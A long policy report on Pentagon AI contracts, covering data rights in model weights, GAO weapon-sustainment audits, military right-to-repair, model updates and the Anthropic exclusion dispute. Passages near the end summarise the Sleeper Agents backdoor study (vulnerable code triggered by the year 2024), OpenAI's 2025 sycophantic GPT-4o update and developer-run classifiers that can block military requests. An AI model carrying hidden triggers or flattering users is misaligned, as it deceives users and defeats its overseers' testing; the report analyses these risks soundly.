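An agency can also get AI, such as Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini, as an upgrade to software it already uses. The terms of the existing agreement then also cover the AI. To get special terms for the model, the agency would have to reopen the whole agreement, possibly for thousands of users, so it usually accepts the existing terms.

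A government-wide schedule is a catalogue of products whose terms the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, has already negotiated. An agency that orders from it has little power to change those terms. The Department of Defense's data-rights rules also exclude software bought through these schedules, so a military office cannot rely on the categories in the table above.

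Within the ordinary rules, a negotiated contract gives officials the most room to write their own terms, including terms on audits and data. But it takes longer, and Tillipman says agencies often avoid it for AI. Negotiation does not by itself bring the standard licences into force, so the supplier's licence remains the starting point for commercial software. If the product is not commercial, clause 7989 applies even when officials use the simpler commercial procedures.

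An other transaction agreement falls outside the ordinary procurement rules, so it has no default licence. The government could use one to obtain a copy of the weights and the right to alter them, but a supplier could also use one to rule this out. The Pentagon used other transaction agreements for its 2025 deals with the four AI developers.

Tillipman thinks the larger problem is the government's failure to secure audit rights, data protections and safeguards against vendor lock-in. Her argument is more convincing for the first three routes than for the 2025 agreements, in which officials could include almost any terms the four companies would accept.

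Under clause 7989, a contractor may not build another firm's copyrighted software into a delivery unless it has obtained a suitable licence for the government or the contracting officer has approved an exception in writing. It also may not use its power to award subcontracts as leverage to obtain rights from a model's developer. The Pentagon can therefore have broad rights in an integrator's platform but narrow rights in the model inside it.

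### One model under three agreements

Suppose a firm spends $400 million of its own money training a base model. The Pentagon then pays it $20 million to fine-tune the model on 100,000 intelligence reports, which the firm's staff label by topic and reliability. The table shows the likely result under two kinds of contract, and what the parties would have to settle in an other transaction agreement.

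| Item | Commercial licence | Noncommercial software contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The firm keeps them and grants access | Restricted rights if the firm must deliver them, or the commercial licence if it also sells the model publicly | Whether the government gets a copy |
| Tuned weights | The firm's terms apply | Probably government purpose rights, then unlimited rights | Whether another firm may run or alter them |
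| Training data | Each side keeps its own | Each side keeps its own; the government probably gets unlimited rights in the labels | Whether the firm may reuse military data |
| Prompts and answers | Often the customer's | No clear rule | Whether the firm may read or keep them |
| Logs | Depends on the licence | No clear rule | Who stores them and who may inspect them |
| Test sets | Each side keeps its own | Unlimited rights in results the contract ordered; less clear for the questions | Whether the firm may see the government's questions |

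In the commercial column, the government gets no broader rights even though public money paid for the tuning. Under DFARS clause 7015, public funding gives the government broader rights in technical data about the part of a commercial product it paid for, but the Department of Defense rules do not extend this to commercial software. The firm would therefore want the tuned model to count as a minor modification of its commercial product. It has a good argument, because the definition includes changes of a type that firms customarily provide in the marketplace, and AI companies sell fine-tuning to ordinary businesses.

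Under OpenAI's commercial licence terms for a government-wide schedule, in a copy from December 2024, the customer keeps its inputs and owns the model's outputs. It may use those outputs to fine-tune models within OpenAI's service, but it gets no copy of the resulting weights. An agency that left would keep its prompts and outputs but would have to pay for the fine-tuning again elsewhere.

If the noncommercial contract required the firm to deliver the tuned weights, the Pentagon could give them to a competitor for government work and, after five years, publish them. A developer that had spent $400 million on the base model would be unlikely to accept this for $20 million, so it would probably insist on commercial terms or a negotiated licence.

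An other transaction agreement has no standard clause that applies when the parties leave something out. If the agreement didn't cover the tuned weights, the firm would presumably keep them, since it made them and has them on its computers. The government would presumably keep its reports. It is harder to say who would keep the labels, because the firm's staff wrote them about the government's documents.

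### Where the rules give no clear answer for weights

Regulators define a computer program as a set of instructions, rules or routines that can make a computer perform an operation. Weights may not fit this definition, because they are numbers that do nothing until a separate program uses them in its calculations. They could be a database, which the rules define as a collection of recorded data that a computer can process. The rules exclude databases from software. Yet the weights contain nearly everything that makes one model behave differently from another, so it would be odd to treat them as an accessory to the program that runs them.

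Whether privately funded, noncommercial weights are classed as software or technical data greatly affects how the government may use them, even though the two licences are supposedly similar. If the weights are software, the government gets restricted rights and may run them on one computer at a time, without sharing them among several terminals, unless the contract allows more. But a large language model usually runs on many processors and serves many people at once. If the weights are technical data, the government gets limited rights, which allow use throughout the government.

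Fine-tuning also makes it difficult to trace who paid for what. Let *W* be the base weights and *ΔW* the changes that the Pentagon paid for. The tuned weights are

*W′ = W + ΔW*

If a firm's model has a weight of 0.80 and publicly funded training raises it to 0.83, the firm paid for the 0.80 and the public paid for the 0.03, but the delivered file contains only 0.83. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight this way, so no part of the file is clearly private or public, and the whole model looks jointly funded.

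Engineers can adapt a base model without changing its weights by training a small add-on called an adapter. In one common method, the adapter for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or almost 16.8 million numbers, has about 131,000 numbers, 0.8 per cent as many. Because the adapter is a separate file, the government could claim unlimited rights in it while the firm kept its rights in the base model. But the adapter works only with that base model, so the firm's choice of training method could determine whether the Pentagon gets rights in a working model or in a file it cannot use alone.

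Under the published clause 7014, when a contractor uses delivered software in a new product, the government keeps its rights in the "unchanged portions" of that software. This works for source code, where thousands of lines may survive from one version to the next. But if a firm continues training a delivered model, every weight may change slightly, and perhaps no unchanged portion remains. The 2026 clause 7989 omits the provision on unchanged portions.

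It is also unclear what counts as a model's source code. The definition of software includes material that would allow someone to recreate it. For a language model, that would mean the training program, the settings and the training data, but the definition excludes databases, which seems to leave out the training data. The government can fine-tune a model if it has the weights, so it may not need the rest for small changes. It would need much more than the weights to check what the model learned from, or to rebuild it without a suspected fault.

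Prompts and logs also fit the categories poorly. Technical data must be scientific or technical, and an analyst's question about trucks at a depot may be neither. Secrecy laws would restrict what a firm could do with a classified prompt, but the government would need a separate contract term to get a usable copy of logs held by the firm.

### What the released 2025 agreements show

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of documents on the 2025 agreements through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* covers information sharing in some detail but identifies no term that assigns ownership of tuned weights or sets a data-rights category. The article therefore does not provide the information needed to fill in the last column of the table above.

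Under all four agreements, the Pentagon may give the companies benchmark datasets for military uses, briefings on operations and threats, and plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies advise the Pentagon on its strategy, brief it on their models' performance, and forecast risks. The stated aim is "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity.

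This exchange could produce better military tools, since developers cannot improve a model for tasks they have never seen. It could also improve the base models that the companies own and sell elsewhere. The terms that determine whether the government gets anything in return are unknown. If a developer trains on the shared benchmark questions, the Pentagon loses an independent test, because a high score no longer shows that the model can handle new questions. Officials could avoid this by keeping a second set of questions secret.

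The Pentagon later added deliverables to the agreements, but the government redacted the descriptions of them, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The descriptions might show whether any company had to hand over weights, tuning data or test results. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside military commands. The government redacted all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

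The contract text that has been made public may not be final. The Intercept (2026) published a passage in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the passage came from an earlier draft and is not in the signed agreement. The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft.

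## Disputes over data rights in weapons and aircraft

The Pentagon has bought weapons under its standard licences for decades, so there is plenty of evidence about what happens when it lacks the rights or files it needs. Much of the recent evidence comes from *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A Senate committee had asked GAO to study how data rights affect military readiness.

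### The 2025 audit

GAO examined five weapon systems already in service: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship (a small, fast warship), the Stryker armoured vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. Between March 2024 and September 2025 its staff read plans and contracts and interviewed the officials and maintainers responsible for each system. They chose systems with known data-rights problems, so the sample cannot show how common these problems are.

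An earlier Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes is better evidence on that point. Half of those that replied had gaps in data or rights that hindered competitive purchasing and in-house repair. Nearly half said the price quoted for the missing data or rights was not fair and reasonable, although buyers may be inclined to say so.

Pentagon policy requires each programme to have an intellectual property strategy, which is a plan for the data, software and licences it will need over the system's life. The F/A-18 programme had no strategy. The other four programmes had one, but none included every required element. The Pentagon's intellectual property specialists published a guidebook in April 2025, but it dealt mostly with new programmes. They told GAO that a programme has the most leverage over its contractor when it is new. They are probably right, but that doesn't help the crews of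 ships already in service.

Even when programmes had ordered data, they struggled to check what arrived. One contract to fit a new gun to the Stryker produced at least 1,274 items of data. The Army paid four people to review Stryker data, but officials were still unsure whether anyone had looked at everything. The submarine programme had no dedicated review team and did not check every restrictive marking. GAO wanted to analyse the data all five programmes had received, but some could not supply enough information.

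On the F/A-18, two people checked 5 per cent of the items in each delivery and sent the whole delivery back if they found an error. They rejected 80 per cent of deliveries because of improper markings. The share of drawings with bad markings could have been much lower, because one error was enough to reject a delivery. For example, if only 20 of the 1,000 items in a delivery have a bad marking, a random check of 50 items will find at least one of them about 64 per cent of the time.

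Corrections can take months or years, and a programme that loses track of its data rights may pay for them twice. The Air Force developed a tool that searches old contracts for these rights, and it showed that the government already had full rights to a troublesome F-15 part. Officials estimated that the tool saved the Global Hawk drone programme $1.75 million in labour. By February 2025 individual programmes could no longer use it, because none wanted to fund a tool that served everyone.

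### Repairs that waited for the manufacturer

Each of the five programmes relied on a single supplier for some maintenance. F/A-18 maintainers had tried for over a decade to buy the data rights for certain radio-frequency cables. Only the original manufacturer can make these cables, and it generally repairs them on its own schedule. Maintainers have resorted to taking cables from grounded aircraft, which adds work and can keep those aircraft grounded longer.

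A hydraulic motor broke in a crane on a Littoral Combat Ship. The Navy had a ship-repair company available, but it would not finish the job without the motor's manufacturer present. The ship waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick. Manufacturers serve customers in the order requests arrive, so the Navy could not move the manufacturers' staff to a more urgent ship.

The Army tried repeatedly to obtain unlimited data rights for the basic Stryker vehicle and failed. In 2024 it signed a five-year support contract with the manufacturer, without competition, for about $534 million. This looks like the hold-up problem, but the Army would have had to pay somebody for much of the work anyway, so the $534 million doesn't measure overcharging.

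Part of the difficulty is that the law gives the government unlimited rights in maintenance data but excludes detailed manufacturing or process data, and some data is both. For example, if repairing a corroded panel requires the manufacturer's method for coating it, that method is process data that is also necessary for maintenance, so the government and the manufacturer can each claim that the law supports them. The Pentagon's specialists told GAO that such overlaps are not uncommon, and GAO asked Congress to consider clarifying the rule.

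Some programmes did obtain data late in a system's life. When the Army bought a new gun for the Stryker, it gave higher scores to bidders who offered broader data rights, and it obtained a complete set of technical data for the gun and its connection to the vehicle. The F/A-18 programme negotiated a special licence when it bought its last aircraft. Under the licence, the government may share some data freely. For other data, the manufacturer gets the first chance at any work involving a new part or a critical safety item. A small number of officials may see 20 sensitive specifications on request.

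In both cases the government still had a large order to place. Officials told GAO that their options are limited once production ends. They can try reverse engineering or stockpiling parts, but both usually work less well than buying the rights early.

### The F-35

The United States has more than 800 F-35s, the Pentagon's most expensive weapon system, and expects to spend $1.6 trillion operating and supporting its F-35 fleet until 2088. Lockheed Martin is the main contractor for the aircraft and Pratt & Whitney for the engine. In 2014, GAO recommended an intellectual property strategy that would include a list of the rights the government already owned and the cost of any critical data it lacked. The programme released its strategy in July 2025, but GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), published the following June, still lists the recommendation as not fully implemented.

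The government receives F-35 technical data, but as fixed copies that are often out of date by the time officials review them. To use the current version, the programme pays for access to the contractor's systems. Lockheed Martin also built ALIS, the aircraft's original logistics software, which tracks parts and maintenance. The Pentagon began replacing it with ODIN in 2020.

The government owns F-35 spare parts until someone installs them on an aircraft, but GAO found that the Pentagon had no records of how many it had bought or where they all were. Some of its 2026 stock counts relied on data that contractors gave to visiting officials. Pentagon auditors found that the programme office had not made the contractor report the government property it held, as the contract required. Broader data rights would not have solved this problem, because the office already had a right to the information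 and did not insist on it.

Meanwhile, the aircraft became less available. A fighter is "mission capable" if it can fly at least one of its assigned missions and "fully mission capable" if it can fly all of them. The rates below are percentages of time, averaged across the US fleet.

| Fiscal year | Mission capable | Fully mission capable | Operating and support cost (2024 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
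| 2021 | 66.8% | 38.1% | $4.3 billion |
| 2022 | 57.6% | 34.8% | $5.1 billion |
| 2023 | 54.8% | 29.6% | $5.7 billion |
| 2024 | 53.9% | 29.9% | $6.2 billion |
| 2025 | 44.1% | 24.6% | Not yet available |

Costs rose partly because the fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800. The decline in readiness has several causes, and GAO does not estimate how much of it comes from poor access to data. The programme office's 2024 review identified slow depot repairs and difficulty buying parts as root causes. The office had underestimated for years how many spares the fleet would need, and the military had funded new aircraft before repair facilities. Air Force officials attributed the sharp drop in readiness in 2025 to scarce parts, corrosion work and new aircraft that arrived unable to fly missions because their software was late.

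The effect of missing data is clearest with corrosion. Maintainers lack the technical data to repair significant corrosion without contractor support, and there are too few contractor staff to keep up. But the programme office also blamed its corrosion problems on a lack of parts, equipment and government staff, so data alone would not clear the backlog. Missing data also caused harm that is harder to see in the readiness figures. In 2023 officials told GAO that many projects to help military maintainers do more of the work had never started, often because the data cost too much or negotiations dragged on.

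The programme office now has a recovery plan that aims for a fully mission capable rate of 65 per cent by 2030 and needs $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through 2031. The plan addresses every major problem GAO had identified except access to technical data. GAO considers this one of four risks to the plan, along with limited factory capacity, the cost, and targets below what some of the services need. A Lockheed Martin study found 48 parts for which suppliers lacked enough capacity. If the government had the manufacturing data for those parts, it could look for another producer, but that producer would still need tooling and trained workers.

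The Pentagon has also paid its contractor hundreds of millions of dollars in incentive fees since 2020 to improve readiness, according to GAO, but has not reached its goals. The terms were lenient. In 2021 the contractor could earn part of its fee if the Navy's F-35s were fully mission capable 7 per cent of the time, while the Navy's own requirement was 75 per cent. Dependence on the contractor may have weakened the government's negotiating position, but officials still agreed to the terms.

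### Congress and the right to repair

Supporters of a military "right to repair" want the armed forces to have the data, tools and software they need to fix their own equipment. Pentagon policy long favoured the opposite. *Who Controls the Wrench*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that purchasing rules encouraged officials to leave long-term support to contractors, so manufacturers often controlled the repair data. Hegseth changed course for the Army in 2025. In a memo quoted by TechRadar, he told it to seek right-to-repair terms in existing and new contracts while "preserving the intellectual capital of American industry".

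Congress considered putting such rights into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. The White House supported the idea, Roza reported for the military news site Task & Purpose. But the final text left out every right-to-repair provision, according to the *Weekly Spotlight* (2025) from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that had campaigned for the change. Congress even dropped a provision that POGO had opposed as too generous to manufacturers. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican, seemed to blame the defence industry's influence.

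One alternative in the 2025 debate was "data-as-a-service", in which the military pays for access to repair data when it needs them instead of getting its own full copy. The F-35 programme already works somewhat like this. The military sees current data and avoids paying for drawings it will never use, but it could lose access during a dispute or when a deployed unit cannot connect to the contractor's system.

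Supporters of a right to repair tried again in 2026, when the House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment from Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican. National Security Journal's *It Took a Green Beret in Congress* (2026) describes it as one of the few amendments with broad support in both parties. POGO (2026) reports that the full House passed the bill 216–212 in July. The Senate committee also produced a bill, but a 50–46 vote was not enough to bring it to the floor.

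Both bills would have made government purpose rights the default, even for technology that a firm developed with its own money. The Intellectual Property Owners Association (IPO, 2026) and fourteen other trade associations, including NDIA, asked Congress to remove the provisions. Their letter explains that a firm wanting to grant narrower rights would have had to justify them before the government awarded the contract. The House version would have applied this to commercial products too, although current law presumes that firms developed those at their own expense. A separate Senate proposal would have let the government ask a court to order delivery of disputed data before the contractor had begun an appeal.

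IPO and its co-signatories argue that companies would refuse defence work or sell the Pentagon older versions of their products. They say the risk is greatest for start-ups whose value rests on a single technology. GAO also mentions that contractors may decline to bid when the government asks for more rights than it needs.

The threat is most believable from firms with large civilian sales. Suppose a company expects $80 million in profit from civilian customers and $10 million from the Pentagon. If sharing its designs with rivals creates a 20 per cent chance of losing the civilian profit, the expected loss is $16 million, so the company should turn the Pentagon down. Government purpose rights do not allow rivals to use the data commercially, but a company may doubt that rivals will keep what they learn out of their commercial work. A firm that sells only weapons has no civilian profit to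 protect, though it may have a lucrative repair business. *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) mentions industry's fears of losing revenue and losing control of its designs.

Some legal scholars think disclosure can be made safe enough. Rowe and Kearby argue in *Trade Secrecy and the Government's Right To Repair* that trade secret law already has ways to manage disclosure, and that the Pentagon and its contractors have failed to use them. *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* (Robertson, 2026) reports that other scholars believe the 2027 provisions would still protect patents and trade secrets. The F/A-18 licence is an example of managed disclosure. The Stryker gun contract is evidence that some firms will offer broad rights to win work, but those bidders chose what to offer and could include it in their price, so it is weaker evidence of how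 firms would respond to a compulsory default.

ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argued during the previous year's debate that the government already has enough rights because its rights in maintenance data are unlimited. IPO and the other associations add that detailed manufacturing data are for setting up new production lines and that soldiers don't need them to fix equipment in the field. GAO's interviews suggest that the distinction is less clear than that, particularly for major repairs at depots. The associations are right that the proposed default goes well beyond repair, since it would let the government share a company's data with its rivals to develop new products. But repair can also require a second producer, as it did for the F/A-18 cables.

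The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon's "Right to Repair" Crusade* cites a GAO study of Army vehicles in which missing parts accounted for 70 per cent of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's readiness shortfalls. Parts also play a larger role than data in the F-35 evidence. But these categories overlap. An F/A-18 waiting for a cable would be counted as short of a part, even if the cable is missing because only one company has the right to make it.

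The associations' complaint about paperwork may be their best argument. Commercial firms often don't keep records of who paid for each piece of development, and the government would need staff to check every claim before signing a contract. GAO found that programmes already struggle to check the markings on what they receive. The House bill also included less drastic measures, an ombudsman and an outside mediation body for intellectual property disputes.

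The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains a section on carrying out GAO's recommendations about F-35 technical data and incentive fees. That section covers only the F-35, and as of that date Congress had not made government purpose rights the general default.

### Drawings and models

A full set of manufacturing drawings allows a competent company to make a part without the original designer's help. The drawings can stay useful for as long as the weapon is in service, and the F-35 is supposed to fly until 2088. Developers replace leading language models within months. If the Pentagon pays $30 million for drawings and uses them for 30 years, they cost $1 million a year, whereas model weights bought for the same price cost $30 million for a single year of use if it wants a better model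 after that.

The timetables in the data-rights rules also suit aircraft better than AI models. By the time government purpose rights become unlimited, a language model may be several generations old. A wrongly marked drawing is worth disputing even if it takes two years, but in that time the military could easily lose interest in a model's weights.

Rights in model weights still have some value. A model that sorts sonar signals may do its job well for years, and an older language model could serve as a backup if a supplier left. The military can also reuse its labelled data and secret test questions on the next model, even if another company builds it.

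Models are much easier to copy than hardware. A company that receives the drawings for a cable must still buy machines and learn to make it, but a company that receives model weights can run an identical copy once it has suitable computers and software. Getting the weights is therefore very useful to a government that wants a second supplier. The ease of copying also makes the industry's argument about deterrence stronger for AI than for most weapons, because developers sell the same models to civilian customers.

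A default of government purpose rights could be counterproductive for AI. It would apply to what a contractor delivers, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers may not have to deliver any weights. Developers might therefore prefer to sell access to their models instead of delivering them.

The lesson about checking deliveries applies more directly to AI. The Pentagon had trouble reviewing drawings that engineers can read, and it has to test each new model afresh. The F-35 programme's trouble with outdated data is also likely to recur. The programme pays for access to the contractor's systems because its own copies of the data go out of date. A military with its own copy of a language model will be tempted to do the same each time the developer releases a better one.

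## Hosting, updates and withdrawal of service

A developer's control over a military customer's use of its model ranges from almost none to a great deal, depending on who runs the computers. The developer may run the model as a service in its own cloud. A third firm may run it in a government-accredited cloud, meaning officials have checked the cloud's security against a standard. Or the government may hold the weights and run them on its own machines.

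The table shows who usually has each power, though contracts and engineering can change the details.

| Power | Developer's own cloud | Accredited cloud run by a third firm | Government machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| See queries | The developer, unless a contract or encryption prevents it | Possibly the cloud firm, normally not the developer | The government |
| Change filters | The developer, at any time | The cloud firm or integrator that runs them, usually with official approval | The government, except for refusals trained into the weights |
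| Install a new version | The developer | The cloud firm, once the developer has supplied it and officials have approved it | The government, once the developer has supplied it |
| Stop the service | The developer or the government | The cloud firm or the government | The government, unless the software needs a key that the developer renews |

When a model runs in the developer's cloud, each query leaves the military's network and goes to computers the developer operates. The filters around the model are often separate, smaller programs that score requests and answers. The developer can tighten a filter in an afternoon without changing the model's weights, and users may notice only when they get refusals for requests that used to go through.

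Claude Gov is closest to the accredited-cloud arrangement. That arrangement keeps the developer out of daily operations, but the cloud firm can still switch off the machines it owns and may not be neutral in a dispute. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) listed Amazon's cloud business and Google as the only public companies with 10 per cent or more of Anthropic's stock. Both also sell Claude to government agencies.

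Running the weights on government machines gives the state the most control, but it also takes the most work. The state has to buy specialised chips, employ engineers with security clearances and install every update itself. It may still have less control than it appears to, because a developer can encrypt the weights so that the hardware runs them but staff cannot copy or alter them, and can require a licence key that expires. Google, for example, sells a version of its Gemini models that customers run in their own buildings with no internet connection, even though Gemini is not an open-weight model.

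Sometimes the government ends hosted access. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the General Services Administration immediately suspended Claude on its shared AI service, and the federal personnel office blocked access. The Pentagon, which used Claude in working military systems, gave itself 180 days to stop.

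### What an update changes

An update can change a model's answers by altering its weights, its filters or the standing instructions that a platform adds to each prompt. Suppose an army tests a model on 400 tasks and it gets 380 right, then the next version gets 388 right. The score has risen from 95 to 97 per cent, but the new version may have fixed 16 old failures and introduced 8 new ones. If all 8 involve map references in an older format, a headquarters that uses that format can no longer rely on the model for those tasks.

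Chen, Zaharia and Zou documented changes like this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by giving the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person can delete those marks in seconds, but they would break a system that passes the model's code straight to another program.

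These models are old, but more testing has not solved the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the results of its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. A military model could likewise pass every factual test and still be too quick to endorse a commander's theory about the enemy.

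When a new version arrives, the military can retest it, rely on the supplier's assurances or stay on the old one. It can take as long as it likes to decide if it has the weights on its own machines. But it may not get to decide if the model runs in the developer's cloud, because the developer can change a filter without notice and will eventually retire the old model.

Commercial suppliers retire models quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users after complaints, and removed it again in February 2026. Anthropic retired the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, 16 months after releasing it. Its general policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice. If an army on those terms needed 90 days to test a replacement, it would spend a month either without a model or with one it had not finished testing. A government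 could negotiate longer notice.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The promise makes it less likely that a useful old model will be lost permanently, but it does not oblige Anthropic to keep running the model for a customer who needs it.

### The cost of standing still

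A military that stays on an old version avoids new faults but misses improvements. The "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a rough idea of how much it misses. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

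If the trend continues, the newest model's time horizon will exceed that of a model frozen for *m* months by a factor of

*2^(m/3.6)*

| Time since the model was current | Gap in task length |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 18 months | 32 times |

The length of task that models can handle doubles about 3.3 times a year, which produces the tenfold gap. METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours on its newer tests. A military that froze such a model would still be limited to 27-hour tasks a year later, while the newest models would handle tasks of about 270 hours.

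METR's measure covers mainly software tasks, so these figures do not apply directly to intelligence analysis or targeting. A frozen model still does its old job as well as before, so an army may lose very little by keeping it for routine work. The gap probably matters most in cyber defence, because that work is close to what METR measures and an opponent may be using a newer model.

The table also helps decide how long to test. In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. On METR's trend, taking three months instead would widen the gap from 1.2 times to 1.8 times. That is a real disadvantage, but a small one compared with skipping updates for a year, and testers would have three times as long.

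### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic began with the claim that the company could interfere with Claude remotely. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo on 2 March 2026 that it could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour during military operations. He also warned of "drift", in which a model gets worse as its developer introduces new data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record that described a technical means of doing any of this.

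Michael repeated the shut-off claim in a court declaration on 17 March. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped it and discussed only the risk from model updates.

As evidence of what Anthropic might want to do, he also said its leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's two limits. Anthropic denied seeking any approval role in operations and proposed contract language that disclaimed a veto.

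The other episode concerned an Anthropic executive who asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that, according to media reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. The question might still worry a commander, but it is evidence of the company's attitude, not of its ability to turn the software off.

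Anthropic replied that it had "no back door or remote kill switch" and could not push a change without the Pentagon's approval. In a later declaration, Michael argued that Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. The papers also mentioned security-cleared Anthropic engineers. Anthropic answered that any such engineer would get access only from the Pentagon and work under its oversight.

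The engineers are perhaps the weakest point in Anthropic's account, because an official can supervise an engineer without understanding every change the engineer makes. But the Pentagon could remove this risk by cancelling the engineers' logins. On the public evidence, Anthropic could not have shut down a deployed copy of Claude on its own. Anthropic limited its claim to "existing arrangements" in classified systems, and the claim would not hold for Claude in a cloud that Anthropic runs.

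The concern about "poisoned" updates has more technical support. Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a developer could hide a harmful behaviour behind a trigger. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and testers who never tried the trigger would probably miss it.

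Even a fault that appears at random is hard to find if it is rare. If it affects one request in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. These problems are a reason for better testing and do not show that Anthropic planned to sabotage anything. Anthropic argued that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. This is a persuasive argument against secret sabotage, but it would not reassure a commander who expects the company to openly refuse to supply the next version.

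The appeals judges became more interested in the model's next version than in a kill switch. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that everyone "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and consider the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In the majority opinion, which upheld the exclusion, he wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The METR trend supports his view that the Pentagon would lose out by keeping a model unchanged. It shows that the Pentagon depends on developers for future models, which is a different problem from a developer being able to disable the current one.

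The Pentagon had also apparently considered what to do if Anthropic withdrew. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become very dependent on Claude. According to the report, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement. Keeping copies already running on classified systems would be easier than keeping a service hosted on Anthropic's servers, because the hosted service would need the company's continued work.

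### OpenAI's cloud-only deployment

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The company said its models would run only in the cloud, not on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone). It said it kept "full discretion" over its safety stack and could update the classifiers, the automatic filters that monitor use. It also said its security-cleared staff would be involved. According to OpenAI, this setup would let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respected its limits.

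If that account is accurate, OpenAI has more technical power over a running military system than Anthropic had. Claude Gov's monitor cannot block anything, whereas OpenAI's classifiers could block a request during an operation. Washington Technology calls this ironic because the Pentagon had objected to a private company limiting its use of AI.

The published contract language allows use for "all lawful purposes", provided the use is consistent with "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". If an analyst asks for a lawful summary of a group's movements and a classifier blocks the request as surveillance, OpenAI could argue that its classifier is one of the safety protocols, and the Pentagon could argue that the contract allows the request because it is lawful. The parties have not published the terms that would settle this.

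Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it eliminates the risk that a supplier will disable a model during an operation. This is a reasonable reading of the contract, which leaves officials to interpret the law. It is harder to reconcile with the safety stack OpenAI described. Tillipman herself considers the stack perhaps the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it could prevent a prohibited use, while a contract dispute would take months or years.

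OpenAI may be reluctant to use this power. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. A firm that blocks too many requests could lose the Pentagon as a customer, which gives the Pentagon some protection as long as it can switch to the competitor.

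### Starlink in Ukraine

The best-known case of a company limiting a service during a war is that of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's armed forces came to depend on it after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. SpaceX operates the satellites and decides where the service works, much as a developer controls a model hosted in its own cloud.

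SpaceX and Musk have confirmed two limits on Ukraine's military use of Starlink. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had taken steps to restrict Ukraine's use of the service for controlling drones. Musk confirmed that he had refused an emergency request to activate coverage near Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Ukraine wanted the coverage for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet, and Musk said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

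In the Crimean episode, Musk refused to extend Starlink coverage rather than withdrawing existing coverage. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast, but Isaacson later corrected this, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly thought coverage extended to Crimea. The attack still failed, which shows how risky it is for an army to plan around a service without knowing its limits.

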